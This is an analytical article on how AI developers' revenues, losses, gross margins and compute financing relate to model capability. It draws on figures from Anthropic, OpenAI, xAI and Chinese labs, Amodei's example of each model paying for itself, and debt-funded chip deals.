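Revenue can also rise or fall without any change in the models. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. If one of them left, sales could fall by more than Moonshot earns in a year. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many people and businesses have yet to adopt them.

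### What a loss can mean

A company may burn money because it does a lot of research, because it charges too little, or because few people want its product. These three invented companies each lose $1 billion a year:

| $ billion | Heavy research | Cheap pricing | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Cost of serving customers | −0.8 | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| Research | −2.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
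| Unused computing capacity | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| **Result** | **−1.0** | **−1.0** | **−1.0** |
| Gross margin | 60% | −15% | 50% |

When a company loses money, high research spending with a healthy gross margin suggests that research is the cause, while a low or negative gross margin suggests low prices. Weak demand is harder to spot because companies rarely report unused capacity separately. If the company in the last column counted unused capacity as a cost of serving customers, its gross margin would be −125%, and its prices would appear to be too low. Distinguishing weak demand from low prices would require knowing how much customers use the models and how much capacity is idle.

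Several of these causes often apply to the same company. Z.ai spent almost seven times its revenue on research compute in the first half of 2025, so research was the main reason for its loss. MiniMax's consumer apps had a gross margin of 4.7% in the first nine months of that year, compared with 69.4% for its services for developers and businesses. Margins that differ this much within one company are a poor measure of how good its models are.

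OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $8.8 billion on inference, including about $3.9 billion for free users. Its gross margin was 33%, and would have been 63% without the cost of serving free users. Offering ChatGPT for free therefore adds a lot to OpenAI's losses without changing how capable the model is.

SpaceX rented out data centres it had built for xAI's own models, which may be a sign of weak demand for those models. Losses from weak demand are the most worrying kind for anyone judging capability, because customers may be avoiding a poor model. But customers may also be avoiding a good model with poor sales support, or SpaceX may have rented out the capacity because it got an attractive price.

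### Does each model pay for itself?

In 2025 Dario Amodei gave an extreme example of how a company's losses can grow even though each of its models is profitable. In the first year, the company spends $100 million training a model. In the second, that model brings in $200 million, and the company spends $1 billion training the next one. In the third, the second model brings in $2 billion, and the company spends $10 billion on another. It therefore loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third.

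From the second year on, the result depends on two numbers:

result = training cost × (r/g − 1)

In Amodei's example, each model brings in $2 for every dollar spent training it, and each new model costs 10 times as much to train as the last. The company therefore loses an amount equal to 80% of its training budget every year. If each model cost twice as much as the last, the company would break even. The loss therefore depends as much on how fast the company increases its training spending as on how well its models sell.

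The example leaves out the cost of running the model. At a gross margin of 40%, which Anthropic projected for 2025, $80 million of the $200 million is left after serving customers. The model would need 15 months of sales to earn back its $100 million. At 65%, Rhodium's more recent estimate for Anthropic, it would need a little over nine months.

The $100 million may also leave out research costs. If it covers only the final training run, and research compute costs as much relative to that run as it did at OpenAI in 2024, developing the model costs about $1 billion. A model that brings in $200 million a year would then have no realistic chance of paying for itself, unless later models also benefit from the research.

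Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the argument on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish results for each model, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025:

| August–December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | about 6 |
| Inference | about −4 |
| Staff, excluding research | about −1 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
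| Legal, offices and administration | −0.2 |

OpenAI made a gross profit of around $2 billion between GPT-5's release and its replacement, a margin of about 30%. After other costs, excluding research, it roughly broke even, and it probably made a loss after paying Microsoft its share of revenue. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months on sale to recover that spending, but OpenAI replaced it after four, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

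It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's research spending should count as a cost of GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues included spending only from April onward, which leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that GPT-5 relied on. But some of the $5 billion they counted will help later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 makes that model look less profitable. Their result is evidence against the claim that every model already pays for itself, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was a bad investment.

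*Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, by the industry critic Where's Your Ed At, argues that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion in 2024 even without the cost of training models. Sevilla and colleagues found that the company's revenue of $4 billion that year roughly matched its costs, but they left out all research spending and the shares given to employees. Those exclusions probably account for most of the disagreement.

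Anthropic's results for 2026 are more favourable to Amodei's argument. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In that second quarter it also made an operating profit after paying for research on future models, so its existing models were earning enough to fund their successors, at least briefly. Revenue per dollar of compute then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter.

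Whether a model pays for itself also depends on its competitors, because an excellent model can lose money if a rival releases a better one three months later. A mediocre model can be profitable if it was cheap to develop and its customers stay.

### Profit from doing less research

A developer can quickly become profitable by cutting research. Suppose a company has $10 billion of revenue and spends $5 billion on serving customers and other running costs, plus $6 billion on research. It loses $1 billion. If it cuts research to $2 billion, it makes a profit of $3 billion, and its current model is just as good as before. But at the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the best competing models would be about seven points better after six months, and customers could start to leave.

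Anthropic came close to breaking even in 2026 even as its compute bill nearly tripled, from $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, from $4.7 billion to $17 billion. But a larger compute bill doesn't necessarily mean more research, because serving more customers also takes compute.

Rhodium's margin estimate allows a rough split between research compute and the compute used to serve customers. If serving customers cost 35% of revenue in all three quarters, and all of that was compute, research compute was about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, $1.5 billion in the second and $4 billion in the third. On those figures, Anthropic made its operating profit in the second quarter, when it spent least on research compute, and returned to a loss in the third, when that spending more than doubled.

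The split is uncertain because the margin probably changed during the year, and the expensive short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter may have gone to customers rather than research. Still, the split shows why the return to a loss would be a poor reason to expect worse models. The research share of Anthropic's compute bill would be a better guide to its future models than its profit, but the company doesn't publish that share.

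Profit is even less useful for judging models from Google or Meta, because both companies make most of their money from advertising. They could remain very profitable with a failed model, or report lower profits because they were spending heavily on a good one.

### From revenue to compute

The link between revenue and capability is stronger when the revenue comes first. OpenAI's finance chief describes a loop between models, revenue and compute, and You and Bye describe much the same one. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

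The scaling estimates give an idea of how much this growth is worth. Suppose a company's revenue triples in a year and it spends the same share on training compute at unchanged prices. Its training compute also triples. At nine ECI points for every tenfold increase, that adds

9 × log10(3) = 4.3 points

The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the extra training compute would account for a little under a third of the usual progress. The rest would have to come from better methods. Revenue also helps improve methods by paying for researchers and experiments, but the estimate gives no way to measure how much.

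The company with the most revenue doesn't necessarily have the most compute. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's, but Anthropic was on course to spend little more than half as much as OpenAI on compute that year.

A company can also get compute before it has the revenue to pay for it. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion American building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI found that investors agreed to provide much of the nearly $50 billion in debt for the programme in early 2026, before Anthropic's sales rose sharply. They were lending against revenue they expected Anthropic to earn.

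The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the debt and interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the loans.

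Broadcom's support makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders charge 5.75% on $24 billion of the supported debt but 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without support, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the supported lenders are also repaid first. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if the company that rents them for Anthropic stops paying.

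This money will affect capability slowly. Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of the chip financing by summer 2027, as the equipment arrives. Revenue growth in 2026 helps Anthropic arrange the next such deal, so that growth may not affect training until 2028.

Chinese developers have less revenue to start this loop, and releasing models for free reduces it further. So far they have relied on investors instead. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, nearly six times their combined run-rate revenue. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* concludes that the industry probably depends on the stock market to keep expanding, though a chip shortage limits how much compute Chinese companies can buy even when they have the money.
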